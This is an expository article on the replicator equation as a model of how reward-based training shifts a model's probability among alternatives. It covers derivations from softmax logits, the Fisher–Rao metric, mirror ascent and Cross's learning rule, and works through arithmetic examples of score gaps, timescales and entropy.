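# The replicator equation as a model of how reward concentrates probability

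## Background: scored alternatives and the replicator equation

The replicator equation is a differential equation from evolutionary biology that describes how the shares of competing types change when higher-scoring types grow at the expense of the rest. In machine learning, it is the simplest exact model of how training on rewards concentrates a system's probability on a few of its possible actions.

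Suppose a language model can answer an arithmetic problem in three ways: working step by step, applying a remembered formula, or making a rough estimate. At the start of training, it works step by step 20% of the time, uses the formula 50% of the time and estimates 30% of the time. These methods give the right answer on 90%, 60% and 30% of attempts, respectively. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the methods have average scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the model's overall average is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.57. Training adjusts the model to raise this overall average, and the replicator equation models how the three probabilities change during training.

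In general there are K alternatives. An alternative may be an action, a whole answer or, as here, a way of solving a problem. Alternative i has probability q_i and score r_i. Machine-learning researchers call the score reward, and biologists call it fitness.

### The simplex and the softmax

The probability simplex is the set of all lists (q_1, …, q_K) of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. For K = 3 it is a filled triangle with one alternative at each corner. A corner, or vertex, represents a model that always uses that alternative. Points on an edge represent models that use only the two alternatives at its ends, and the centre of the triangle gives each alternative probability 1/3. The model in the example starts inside the triangle, closer to the formula corner than to the other two. A face is the part of the simplex where all the probability is on a chosen subset of the alternatives,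 so each edge is a face.

Neural networks do not usually hold probabilities directly. They compute unconstrained numbers, the logits, and convert them. In the simplest model each alternative has its own logit φ_i, and the conversion is the softmax function:

q_i = exp(φ_i) / sum over j of exp(φ_j)

The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. Logits of 0, 0.92 and 0.41 give the example's 20%, 50% and 30%, up to rounding. The ratio q_i/q_j equals exp(φ_i − φ_j), so only differences between logits matter. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes nothing, and 7, 7.92 and 7.41 give the same probabilities. Because the exponential of a finite number is never zero, a softmax model can get arbitrarily close to a corner or an edge of the triangle but never reach it.

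### Where the average score is highest

The quantity that training raises is the expected score,

J(q) = sum over i of q_i r_i

With the scores held fixed, J is linear in the probabilities. Moving 0.1 of probability from the rough estimate to step-by-step work adds 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.06 to the average, whether the model was using step-by-step work rarely or nearly always. Plotted above the triangle, J is a flat, tilted sheet with height 0.9 over one corner, 0.6 over the next and 0.3 over the last, so its highest point is over the first corner.

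In general, let r_max be the best score. No r_i exceeds r_max and the q_i sum to 1, so J(q) is at most r_max. The two are equal only if every alternative that scores below r_max has probability zero. So if one alternative is strictly best, the unique maximum is the vertex that gives it probability 1. If several tie for best, the maximum is attained at every point on the face they span. If the formula had also scored 0.9, every point on the edge between it and step-by-step work would have been optimal.

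Under a linear objective, spreading probability over several alternatives therefore never gives a higher expected reward than always choosing the best one. An even split over the three ways of answering has an expected reward of 0.6, compared with 0.9 for always working step by step. If alternatives tie, any mixture of them has the same expected reward as each one alone. Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui (2026), in *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL*, make this point about diffusion language models, which write a text by filling it in over many rounds instead of from left to right. Many different sequences of rounds can end in the same text. If the reward depends only on the final text, shifting probability among the sequences that lead to it does not change the expected reward.

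The location of the optimum doesn't determine how training approaches it. Many rules would raise J. One could move all the probability to the best alternative in a single jump, shift a fixed amount at every step from the worst surviving alternative to the best, or adjust the logits a little at a time. In the example, each of these can lead towards the same corner, but they pass through different mixtures, and real training stops before reaching it. Whether the formula still has 30% of the probability when training stops, or 0.001%, depends on the rule and on how long it has run. When alternatives tie for the best score, the objective is flat along the whole face, so it doesn't determine the endpoint either. Ahmadi and colleagues observe that sampled training can concentrate probability on a few of the equally good sequences. They attribute this concentration to the optimisation process; the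 flat objective permits it but does not require it.

### The same objects in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the distribution over outputs or actions that a trained system samples from, so the policy in the example is q. An advantage is a score minus a reference level, usually the mean score of the current policy. Initially, step-by-step work has an advantage of 0.9 − 0.57 = 0.33, and the rough estimate has an advantage of −0.27.

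Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a way of training language models, usually scores answers as right or wrong. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open models. In the typical set-up, as Mao, Yu and colleagues describe it in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the model generates a response and a program scores it by checking the final answer or running tests. With rewards of 1 and 0, the expected score on a question is the probability of answering it correctly, which *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) writes as a sum over all the correct answers. If the alternatives are whole answers, all the correct ones tie, so the optimum is a face of the simplex whenever a question has more than one acceptable response.

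Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to the same question. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *DemoPSD* (2026) gives the full formula, which adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero. If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. GRPO then adjusts the model to make answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

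### Reading the replicator equation

The replicator equation is one particular rule for how the probabilities move:

dq_i/dt = q_i (r_i − r̄), where r̄ = sum over j of q_j r_j

Here t is training time, treated as continuous, and r̄ is the mean score under the current q, which equals J(q). The bracketed term is the advantage of alternative i. The alternative's probability grows if it scores above the current mean and shrinks if it scores below.

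The factor q_i makes each alternative's growth proportional to its current probability. Dividing both sides by q_i gives the relative growth rate, r_i − r̄. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) introduce the equation this way in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, postulating that each type's growth rate per head is its payoff minus the average payoff. The numbers at the starting point of the example are:

| Way of answering | q_i | r_i | r_i − r̄ | dq_i/dt |
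|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.20 | 0.9 | +0.33 | +0.066 |
| Formula | 0.50 | 0.6 | +0.03 | +0.015 |
| Rough estimate | 0.30 | 0.3 | −0.27 | −0.081 |

The last column always sums to zero, because q_i r_i and q_i r̄ each add up to r̄ over all the alternatives. The total probability therefore stays at 1. No probability can turn negative either, because an alternative's rate of loss falls toward zero as its probability does, so a point that starts in the simplex stays there.

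The formula's score of 0.6 is above the mean of 0.57, so its share grows at first. But probability is also moving from the rough estimate to better methods, which raises the mean. Once the mean passes 0.6, the formula's share falls from its peak of about 50.5%, even though the formula still gives the right answer six times in ten. Under this equation, an alternative's share grows only while its score is above the mean. Because the mean rises, only the alternative with the best score stays above it in the long run.

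Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how the probabilities move, because the mean rises by that amount too. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have the same effect as scores of 10.9, 10.6 and 10.3. The scores affect the probabilities only through their differences, as logits do in a softmax.

A drawback of proportional growth is that an alternative with q_i = 0 stays at zero however good its score, because the right-hand side of the equation is zero. *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Harper, 2009) uses the standard term for this property, "non-innovative", meaning that new types cannot arise. Variants of the equation with a mutation term lack the property. Without mutation, a model that starts on a face of the simplex stays on that face. For example, a model that starts with no probability on step-by-step work moves along the edge between the formula and the rough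 estimate, and ends up at the formula corner with an average score of 0.6. Every corner is also a fixed point, including the worst one. A model that always estimates has a mean score of 0.3, which is also the score of the only alternative it uses, so its probabilities don't change.

A softmax model never sits exactly on a face or at a corner, so it never gets stuck in this way, but it can come close. Suppose step-by-step work started with a probability of one in a million and the mean score was 0.57. Its relative growth rate would be 0.33, the same as in the table, but its probability would rise by only about a third of a millionth per unit of time. For a long time, an observer who sampled answers from the model would see no sign that a better method was becoming more likely.

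### Where the equation comes from

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker arrived at the equation through the study of animal conflict. Five years earlier, John Maynard Smith and George Price had proposed the evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly a mix of behaviours that a small group of deviants cannot profitably invade. Their definition did not explain how a population reaches such a mix. In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, Taylor and Jonker (1978) described how the mix changes over time. They assumed that each individual keeps one strategy for life and passes it on to its offspring, so that the number of individuals using strategy i grows exponentially at some rate r_i. The whole population then grows at the average rate r̄, and the share of strategy i grows at the rate r_i − r̄. They also mention a mechanism that would favour the fitter strategies without breeding, in which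 individuals tend to switch to whatever is doing well. This is rather closer to what happens in a trained model.

The equation predates their paper. According to *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (Sigmund, 1984), population geneticists had known a version of it since the 1930s, and Manfred Eigen had studied another in 1971 in work on self-copying molecules before the origin of life. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund named the dynamics in 1983 after Richard Dawkins's term "replicator". Dawkins had used the word for anything that gives rise to copies of itself and comes in variants whose properties affect how many copies there are. Hofbauer and Sigmund later surveyed the equation's mathematics and noted that treating the shares as smooth functions of time means assuming either that the population is infinitely large or that the shares are averages over many populations.

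Most of that mathematics deals with a harder case than the one in the example. In biology, fitness usually depends on what the rest of the population is doing. An aggressive animal, for instance, does well among timid animals and badly among other aggressive ones. Taylor and Jonker derived the equation with growth rates r_i, then immediately replaced them with a fitness that depends on the current mix of strategies. The basic model of reward training leaves out this dependence, so step-by-step work scores 0.9 whether the model being trained uses it once in a hundred attempts or every time.

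Sigmund calls equations of this kind "almost trivial" when the scores are fixed. If self-copying molecules reproduce independently at constant rates, all but one species die out, barring exact ties, and the information the others encoded is lost. Eigen and Schuster wanted to know how early life could have avoided that loss, which led them to networks of molecules that help one another replicate.

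## From a linear objective to the replicator equation

Taylor and Jonker derived the replicator equation from reproduction. A model trained on rewards does not reproduce, so the equation needs a different derivation there, and the obvious starting point is the objective J(q) = sum of q_i r_i. The objective assigns a value to every point of the simplex, but a training rule also needs a direction and a speed. The direction of steepest ascent is defined only when there is a way to measure the length of a step.

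To see why, write v_i for a small change in q_i. The v_i must sum to zero, so that the total probability stays at 1. The gain in J is the sum of r_i v_i, however one measures the step. The steepest direction is the one with the largest gain per unit of length, and that does depend on the measure. Take ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) length, the square root of the sum of v_i². The steepest ascent is then

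dq_i/dt = r_i − (1/K) × sum over j of r_j

which Harper and Safyan (2020), in *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics*, call the projection dynamic. It compares each score with the plain average of the scores, whereas the replicator equation uses the average weighted by q. In the arithmetic example the plain average is 0.6. Step-by-step work therefore gains 0.3 per unit of time, the formula stays at 50%, and the rough estimate loses 0.3. At t = 1 the estimate has no probability left, and the rule needs an amendment to stop it from going negative. The replicator equation needs no such amendment.

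Both rules climb the same J. The replicator equation comes out of the four calculations below, which look quite different from one another.

### Logits that grow at their own scores

Suppose that each logit rises at a rate equal to its alternative's score:

dφ_i/dt = r_i

Ahmadi and colleagues call this "additive payoff dynamics". Finding its effect on the probabilities takes the derivative of the softmax. The logarithm of q_i is φ_i − log(sum over k of exp(φ_k)). A small increase in φ_j changes the first term only if i = j, and it changes the second by q_j times the increase. So the derivative of log q_i with respect to φ_j is δ_ij − q_j, where δ_ij is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by q_i gives

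∂q_i/∂φ_j = q_i (δ_ij − q_j)

The chain rule adds up the effects of all the logits on q_i:

dq_i/dt = sum over j of q_i (δ_ij − q_j) r_j = q_i r_i − q_i × (sum over j of q_j r_j) = q_i (r_i − r̄)

This is the replicator equation. For step-by-step work in the example, the rise in its logit adds 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the growth rate, and the rise in the softmax denominator subtracts 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.114, which leaves 0.066, as before.

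Harper does the calculation in another order, which shows where the mean score comes from. Let q_i = exp(v_i − G), where v_i now stands for a quantity that grows at rate r_i, and G is the number that keeps the sum of the q_i at 1. This requires G to grow at the rate r̄. Since G is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, the mean score in the replicator equation is the growth rate of that logarithm.

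If every logit rises at η r_i for some constant η, the probabilities follow the same path η times as fast.

Some training algorithms use this motion. In *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) obtained one by changing a single line of a standard reinforcement-learning method so that it skips the gradient through the softmax. But most methods keep that gradient, and the chain rule does not imply that a logit grows at its own score. Ahmadi and colleagues chose the flow because its solution is simple, and they call it an idealisation of what the logits do under standard training.

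### Steepest ascent under the Fisher–Rao metric

One reason comes from measuring steps differently. A metric is a rule that assigns a length to every small change, and the rule may vary from point to point. The Fisher–Rao metric assigns to the change v at the point q the squared length

sum over i of v_i² / q_i

or, as a matrix, g_ij = δ_ij/q_i. The statistician C. R. Rao introduced it to bound the error of statistical estimates. Biologists know it as the Shahshahani metric, and Harper shows that on the simplex the two are the same.

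Dividing by q_i makes a change of a given size longer when the alternative is rare. Such a change is also easier to detect from samples. Distinguishing a model that makes rough estimates 51% of the time from one that does so 50% of the time takes about twenty times as many sampled answers as distinguishing 2% from 1%. The KL divergence, KL(q‖p) = sum of q_i log(q_i/p_i), is a standard measure of how far q has moved from p, and it links this length to detectability. For small changes, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is half the squared Fisher–Rao length.

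The gradient of J under this metric is the velocity u whose inner product with any permitted change v equals the gain that v brings:

sum over i of u_i v_i / q_i = sum over i of r_i v_i, for every v that sums to zero

Put everything on one side, and the sum of (u_i/q_i − r_i) v_i is zero for every such v. One such v moves a little probability from alternative j to alternative i and leaves the rest alone. Applied to that v, the equation shows that u_i/q_i − r_i has the same value for i as for j, and hence the same value c for all alternatives. So u_i = q_i (r_i + c). The u_i must also sum to zero, and their sum is r̄ + c, so c = −r̄ and

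u_i = q_i (r_i − r̄)

*On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes* (Montúfar, Rauh and Ay, 2014) derives the same formula for any smooth objective, with the objective's partial derivatives in place of the scores. When the objective is mean fitness, these derivatives are the scores.

At the starting point of the example one can check that each of the two rules is the steepest by its own measure:

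| Rule | Rates for step by step, formula, estimate | Gain in J per unit of Euclidean length | Gain in J per unit of Fisher–Rao length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection dynamic | +0.3, 0, −0.3 | 0.424 | 0.208 |
| Replicator equation | +0.066, +0.015, −0.081 | 0.418 | 0.210 |

The margins are tiny here in the middle of the triangle, but the choice of dynamic matters a great deal near an edge. If step-by-step work started at a probability of one in a million, with the formula and the estimate still in the ratio 5 to 3, the projection dynamic would add 0.3 to its probability per unit of time, while the replicator equation would add only about 0.4 millionths.

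### The natural gradient in the logits

Neural networks produce logits, so it is worth doing the same calculation there. By the softmax derivative, the ordinary gradient of J has the entries

∂J/∂φ_j = sum over i of r_i q_i (δ_ij − q_j) = q_j (r_j − r̄)

In matrix notation this is F r, where F = diag(q) − qqᵀ has q_i (1 − q_i) on its diagonal and −q_i q_j everywhere else. In the example, F r is (0.066, 0.015, −0.081). These values equal the replicator rates, but they are rates of change for the logits rather than the probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent on the logits therefore moves the probabilities along a different path from the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) analyses this form of gradient ascent.

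The matrix F has a second role. If the logits change by a small vector x, the probabilities change by F x, and the squared Fisher–Rao length of that change works out at xᵀF x. Statisticians call F the Fisher information matrix of the softmax. Shun-ichi Amari's natural gradient is the direction of steepest ascent when one measures a step in the parameters by this length, that is, by how much it changes the distribution. To find it, one solves

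F x = F r

One solution is x = r. Adding the same constant c to every entry gives another, because each row of F sums to zero. These are the only solutions when every q_i is positive, since F (x − r) = 0 then forces every difference x_i − r_i to equal the mean of the differences. The natural gradient therefore moves each logit at the rate r_i + c. The softmax cancels c, and the result is the motion that Ahmadi and colleagues assumed.

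Because F has no inverse, the usual formula for the natural gradient multiplies by a pseudo-inverse, as in Müller, Çaycı and Montúfar (2024), *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients*. This is equivalent to choosing the c that makes the entries sum to zero. In the example, the result is (0.3, 0, −0.3), which gives the projection dynamic when used as rates for the probabilities and the replicator equation when used as rates for the logits.

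### Small steps of mirror ascent

Training proceeds in steps, and one can also start from a rule for a single step. Mirror ascent, in the version that uses KL divergence, picks the new distribution q′ that maximises

η × (sum over i of q′_i r_i) − KL(q′‖q)

The first term rewards a high expected score and the second penalises moving far from the current q. The constant η is the step size. Setting the derivative with respect to each q′_i equal to a common constant, which takes care of the requirement that the q′_i sum to 1, gives log(q′_i/q_i) = η r_i + constant, and so

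q′_i = q_i exp(η r_i) / Z, where Z = sum over j of q_j exp(η r_j)

Hennes and colleagues list exponential weights, multiplicative weights, Hedge and entropic mirror descent as names for this update in different fields. For small η, exp(η r_i) is about 1 + η r_i and Z is about 1 + η r̄, so their ratio is about 1 + η (r_i − r̄). The change in q_i is then approximately η q_i (r_i − r̄). Dividing by η and letting η go to zero gives the replicator equation.

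In the example, one step with η = 0.1 takes the probabilities from 20%, 50% and 30% to 20.67%, 50.14% and 29.19%. Dividing the changes by η gives +0.0666, +0.0139 and −0.0806. With η = 0.01, the same calculation gives +0.0661, +0.0149 and −0.0810, already close to the limit.

The steps do not have to be small if the scores are fixed. The update adds η r_i to each logit, up to a shared constant, so ten steps with η = 0.1 end at the same point as one step with η = 1. Müller and colleagues prove a general form of this for linear objectives. At time t, the flow from q(0) reaches the distribution that maximises J(q) − KL(q‖q(0))/t, so running the replicator equation for longer is equivalent to weakening the KL penalty on moving away from q(0).

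With some other finite steps, adding the same amount to every score changes the result. Harper and Safyan use a discrete version from biology that multiplies each share by r_i/r̄. One such step takes the example to 31.6%, 52.6% and 15.8%, but only to 20.6%, 50.1% and 29.2% if every score is 10 higher. The exponential version gives the same result in both cases.

The choice of penalty matters as much as the choice of metric did. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm (2016), in *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization*, study learners that maximise their accumulated payoff minus a convex penalty. The replicator dynamics are one case among many. The KL penalty gets infinitely steep as a share approaches zero, so no share ever reaches zero. A squared Euclidean distance penalty has no such barrier, and small steps under it give the projection dynamic.

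The four calculations agree because they make the same assumption in different forms. For small steps, the KL penalty is half the squared Fisher–Rao length. The natural gradient is the Fisher–Rao gradient written in logits, and when each alternative has its own logit, following it raises each logit at a rate equal to that alternative's score. The calculations are therefore not four separate pieces of evidence for the equation.

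### Cross's learning rule

There is a derivation that never mentions a metric. It uses a rule for learning by trial and error that goes back to the economist John Cross. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, writes it out as follows. The learner draws one alternative i from q, receives a payoff u between 0 and 1, and makes the update

q_i ← q_i + α u (1 − q_i)

q_j ← q_j − α u q_j, for every other alternative j

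where α is a step size between 0 and 1. A rewarded choice becomes more likely, and an unrewarded one leaves everything as it was. The learner keeps no logits and never computes a mean score.

The average change in q_i follows from the two ways in which q_i can move. With probability q_i the learner picks alternative i, and the average gain is then α r_i (1 − q_i). With probability q_j it picks some other alternative j, and the average loss is α r_j q_i. Together:

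q_i × α r_i (1 − q_i) − sum over j ≠ i of q_j × α r_j q_i = α q_i (r_i − r̄)

This is exactly the right-hand side of the replicator equation, multiplied by α, and it holds for steps of any size.

In the arithmetic example, the model works step by step and gets the answer right with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. When it does, with α = 0.1, the probability of step-by-step work rises by 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. With probability 0.39 the model gets the answer right by another method, and the probability of step-by-step work falls by 0.02. The average change is 0.18 × 0.08 − 0.39 × 0.02 = 0.0066, which is α times the 0.066 given by the replicator equation. The rule also reinforces the rough estimate whenever it is right, but the estimate's probability still falls on average because the other methods are right more often.

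The factor q_i appears here because an alternative that the learner tries twice as often has twice as many chances of being reinforced.

A single learner moves at random, so the average over its possible updates does not determine the path it takes. Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed in *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* that the learning process converges to the replicator dynamics in a continuous-time limit. In Garrido-Merchán's statement of the result, α goes to zero, each unit of time contains 1/α updates, and the convergence holds over any fixed finite stretch of time. The theorem therefore does not cover what a learner with a fixed α does in the very long run.

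Börgers and Sarin's result also depends on the details of the learning rule. They used a version of a learning theory that the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller developed in the 1950s. In a working paper with the same title, they report that the learning model has the replicator process as its limit only under certain conditions. Under other conditions, the replicator process still plays a part, but so does "probability matching", psychologists' term for choosing options in proportion to how often they pay off.

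In *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) looked for every rule of this kind whose performance improves, on average, from each period to the next. They found a large variety, all related to the replicator dynamics. This gives the equation some support from outside geometry, though a rule can be related to the replicator dynamics without being identical to them.

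### Whether the metric is arbitrary

A sceptic can object that the answer was in the metric from the start. With 1/q_i in the definition of length, a factor q_i in the equation is no surprise. The objection is fair, and one can make it precise. Let w_i be any positive weights, which may depend on q, and let the squared length of a change be the sum of v_i²/w_i. The same calculation as before gives

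dq_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄_w), where r̄_w is the average score weighted by w

Weights of 1 give the projection dynamic, weights of q_i give the replicator equation, and weights of q_i² give a third rule. All three raise J, so requiring training to improve the expected score is not enough to choose between them.

The standard answer is a theorem of the statistician N. N. Čencov (often spelled Chentsov). It starts from a requirement about equivalent descriptions of the same model. Suppose the model phrases its step-by-step answers in two ways, each half the time, and the phrasing has no effect on the score. We can then describe the model with three alternatives, at 20%, 50% and 30%, or with four, at 10%, 10%, 50% and 30%. The second description adds a random choice of phrasing but no information about how the model solves problems. The method is a sufficient statistic for q, because once we know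 the method, the phrasing gives no further information about q.

The Fisher–Rao length is the same in both descriptions. A change of v_1 in step-by-step work becomes two changes of v_1/2, and 2 × (v_1/2)²/(q_1/2) equals v_1²/q_1. The squared Euclidean length drops from v_1² to v_1²/2. The difference carries over to the dynamics:

| Rule | Description | Step by step, total | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
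| Projection dynamic | three alternatives | +0.300 | 0 | −0.300 |
| Projection dynamic | four alternatives | +0.450 | −0.075 | −0.375 |
| Replicator equation | three alternatives | +0.066 | +0.015 | −0.081 |
| Replicator equation | four alternatives | +0.066 | +0.015 | −0.081 |

Under the projection dynamic, listing the two phrasings separately makes the probability of step-by-step work grow 50% faster, and the probability of the formula shrinks instead of holding steady. The replicator equation gives the same rates whether or not the phrasings are listed separately.

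Čencov proved that only one metric has this property, up to a constant factor. In the version that Montúfar and colleagues state, we choose a metric for each simplex, with two alternatives, three, and so on, and require that splitting alternatives in fixed proportions, as with the two phrasings, never changes a length. Every metric in the sequence must then be C × sum of v_i²/q_i, with the same positive constant C throughout, and any positive C works. Since C affects only the speed, the replicator equation is the only steepest ascent of J, up to a change of time scale, that does not depend on how finely we list the alternatives.

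This answers the charge that the metric is arbitrary, provided one accepts that a prediction should not depend on whether the description distinguishes two phrasings. Somebody describing a learner has good reason to accept this, but an optimiser need not satisfy it. The choice between the phrasings may look random to an observer, but a network produces them with different logits, and gradient steps act on those logits. Under ordinary gradient ascent on the logits, the same split lowers the initial growth of step-by-step work from 0.0139 to 0.0086. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO to natural selection, yet the equation it derives for the probability p of a bad answer contains the square of p(1 − p), whereas the replicator equation for two alternatives contains p(1 − p).

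The Fisher–Rao metric has some connection to practice. Müller and colleagues count proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, among the variants of the natural gradient. But PPO still updates the network's weights by gradient steps, which are not guaranteed to preserve the invariance.

Čencov's theorem also concerns a single distribution, but a language model has one for every prompt. Suppose prompt a comes up with frequency p_a, and the metric multiplies squared Fisher–Rao lengths for that prompt by a weight w_a. Montúfar and colleagues show that the model's distribution on each prompt then follows a replicator equation, with its speed multiplied by p_a/w_a. If all the weights are equal, the distribution for a prompt that comes up ten times as often changes ten times as fast. If the weights equal the frequencies, as in the natural gradient that Sham Kakade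 proposed for reinforcement learning, each distribution changes at the speed set by its own scores, regardless of the prompt's frequency. Montúfar and colleagues derived different weights from different invariance requirements, and they conclude that the right metric depends on which transformations are natural for the problem.

### The assumptions

The derivations rest on five assumptions:

1. The scores r_i stay fixed while the probabilities change. If they depend on q, the chain-rule calculation still goes through at each instant, but the flow need no longer be the steepest ascent of J.
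2. The probabilities can move freely. Each alternative has a logit of its own, and changing one logit affects the other alternatives only through the softmax denominator.
3. The expectations are exact. The flow uses the true r_i and r̄ at every moment, whereas training estimates them from samples, and Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that sampled updates of the replicator type have a higher variance than those of the ordinary softmax gradient.
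4. The steps are infinitesimal. Multiplicative weights with fixed scores can do without this assumption, but Cross's rule and the discrete version from biology need it.
5. The Fisher–Rao metric measures the size of a step. The KL penalty in mirror ascent and the assumption that each logit grows at its own score stand in for it in two of the derivations, and in Cross's rule the particular form of the reinforcement does the same work.

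## The exponential solution and why score gaps concentrate probability

Under these assumptions the replicator equation has an exact solution, and finding it takes only a few lines. The awkward term is r̄, which shifts whenever any probability does, but it drops out when one compares two alternatives. Their relative growth rates are r_i − r̄ and r_j − r̄, so

d/dt log(q_i/q_j) = (r_i − r̄) − (r_j − r̄) = r_i − r_j

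The right-hand side is constant. The logarithm of the ratio therefore moves along a straight line, and the ratio itself is

q_i(t)/q_j(t) = (q_i(0)/q_j(0)) × exp((r_i − r_j) t)

This is the ratio law. It fixes every ratio, and because the probabilities must sum to 1, it also fixes the probabilities:

q_i(t) = q_i(0) exp(r_i t) / sum over j of q_j(0) exp(r_j t)

Each probability at time t is its starting value times exp(r_i t), divided by the sum of these products. In the softmax derivation, each logit starts at log q_i(0) and increases with slope r_i, and applying the softmax to these logits gives the same probabilities.

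Harper notes that statisticians call these solutions exponential families. In physics, the same form is the Boltzmann distribution, with t as the inverse temperature. Montúfar and colleagues show that the probability concentrates on the best-scoring alternative as t goes to infinity and on the worst as t goes to minus infinity. When all the scores differ, every path through the interior of the simplex therefore runs from the worst vertex to the best. The starting distribution determines which path the flow takes and where on that path training begins.

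### How a score gap turns into time

Let alternative 1 have the best score and alternative 2 the second best, with gap Δ = r_1 − r_2. By the ratio law, alternative 1 becomes R times as probable as alternative 2 at

t = (log R + log(q_2(0)/q_1(0))) / Δ

For any positive Δ, however small, this time is finite for every R. Given long enough, an alternative with a fixed advantage of 0.001 ends up with practically all the probability. Ahmadi and colleagues call reward-style optimisation mode-seeking in this sense.

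The time alternative 1 needs to catch up with alternative 2 is inversely proportional to the score gap, but it grows only with the logarithm of the starting handicap, which is the ratio of alternative 2's initial probability to alternative 1's. Suppose alternative 2 starts five times as probable as alternative 1 and the gap is 0.1. The two become equally probable at t = 10 ln 5, or about 16.1. With a gap of 0.01, this happens at about t = 161. If the gap stays at 0.1 but alternative 2 starts 10,000 times as probable, it happens at t = 10 ln 10,000, or about 92.

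Real training stops after some finite time t, and the formula shows how much a given score gap has changed the probabilities by then. By t = 10, a gap of 0.1 has multiplied the ratio of the two probabilities by e, about 2.7, while a gap of 0.001 has multiplied it by about 1.01. Gaps much smaller than 1/t have hardly changed the ratio, so the claim that the best alternative always wins applies in the limit and may not describe a run of a given length.

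The ratio law also involves only alternatives 1 and 2, so the ratio of their probabilities takes the same time to change by a given factor, whatever else the model can do and however often it does it.

### An example with a common bad habit

Suppose a model has three ways of answering a type of problem. An exact method is always right, a shortcut is right 90% of the time, and a guess is right 10% of the time, so their scores are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The model starts out using the exact method 1% of the time, the shortcut 5% and the guess 94%.

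The table tracks the solution. Its last column gives the entropy, H = −sum of q_i log q_i, a standard measure of how widely a distribution is spread. Entropy is zero when one alternative has all the probability, and it is log 3, about 1.10, when three alternatives share the probability equally. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

| t | Exact method | Shortcut | Guess | Mean score | Entropy |
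|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 5.0% | 94.0% | 0.149 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 19.8% | 75.3% | 0.302 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 19.7% | 59.7% | 20.6% | 0.755 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 35.1% | 64.5% | 0.4% | 0.932 | 0.67 |
| 16.1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | under 0.1% | 0.950 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 80.1% | 19.9% | under 0.1% | 0.980 | 0.50 |
| 62 | 99.0% | 1.0% | under 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.06 |

The guess leads until about t = 3.7, when the shortcut overtakes it. The shortcut peaks at 68% near t = 7.4 and leads until t = 16.1, when the exact method becomes the most common choice. The exact method does not reach 99% until t = 62. The guess, which scores 0.9 less than the exact method, is nearly gone by about t = 10. After that, the exact method mainly has to displace the shortcut, which takes much longer because their scores differ by only 0.1.

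In the long run, the scores determine where the replicator flow concentrates probability. The term "mode-seeking" can suggest otherwise, because a mode in statistics is a most probable point, so the process sounds as if it sharpens whatever the model already does most. Here the guess is the mode of the starting distribution, yet its probability is below 0.1% by t = 12. The flow would sharpen the starting distribution only if the scores reflected it. For instance, with r_i = log q_i(0), the solution is proportional to q_i(0) raised to the power 1 + t, and the guess would take over completely.

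The starting distribution still matters if a run ends early. Stopping between t = 3.7 and t = 16.1 produces a model that mostly uses the shortcut. The shortcut would fade with more training, but it is impossible to tell from a sample of the model's answers whether the shortcut is temporary or the one training has selected.

### Entropy can rise before it falls

Diversity can increase before probability concentrates. In the example, entropy nearly quadruples at first, from 0.25 to 0.95 nats by t = 5. As the table shows, one alternative starts with 94% of the probability, so moving probability away from it spreads the distribution out.

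Differentiating H gives the general rule. The rates dq_i/dt sum to zero, which removes one term and leaves

dH/dt = −sum over i of q_i (r_i − r̄) log q_i = −Cov(log q_i, r_i)

where the covariance weights each alternative by q_i. Entropy falls if the probable alternatives tend to be the high-scoring ones, and it rises if the high-scoring ones tend to be rare. At the start of the example the covariance is about −0.15, so entropy climbs at 0.15 nats per unit of time. It peaks at about 1.00 near t = 4.1 and drops to 0.67 near t = 10.4. Then it rises again, very slightly, to 0.69 at t = 16.1, because until that moment the exact method is still rarer than the shortcut. After that it falls for good.

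*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that an update that raises a single logit increases the entropy H if that alternative's probability is below exp(−H) and decreases it if the probability is above. At the start of the example, exp(−H) is 0.78, and raising the logit of either the exact method or the shortcut increases the entropy. By t = 5, the threshold has fallen to 0.39. Raising the shortcut's logit now decreases the entropy because its probability is 60%, while raising the exact method's logit still increases it because its probability is 20%.

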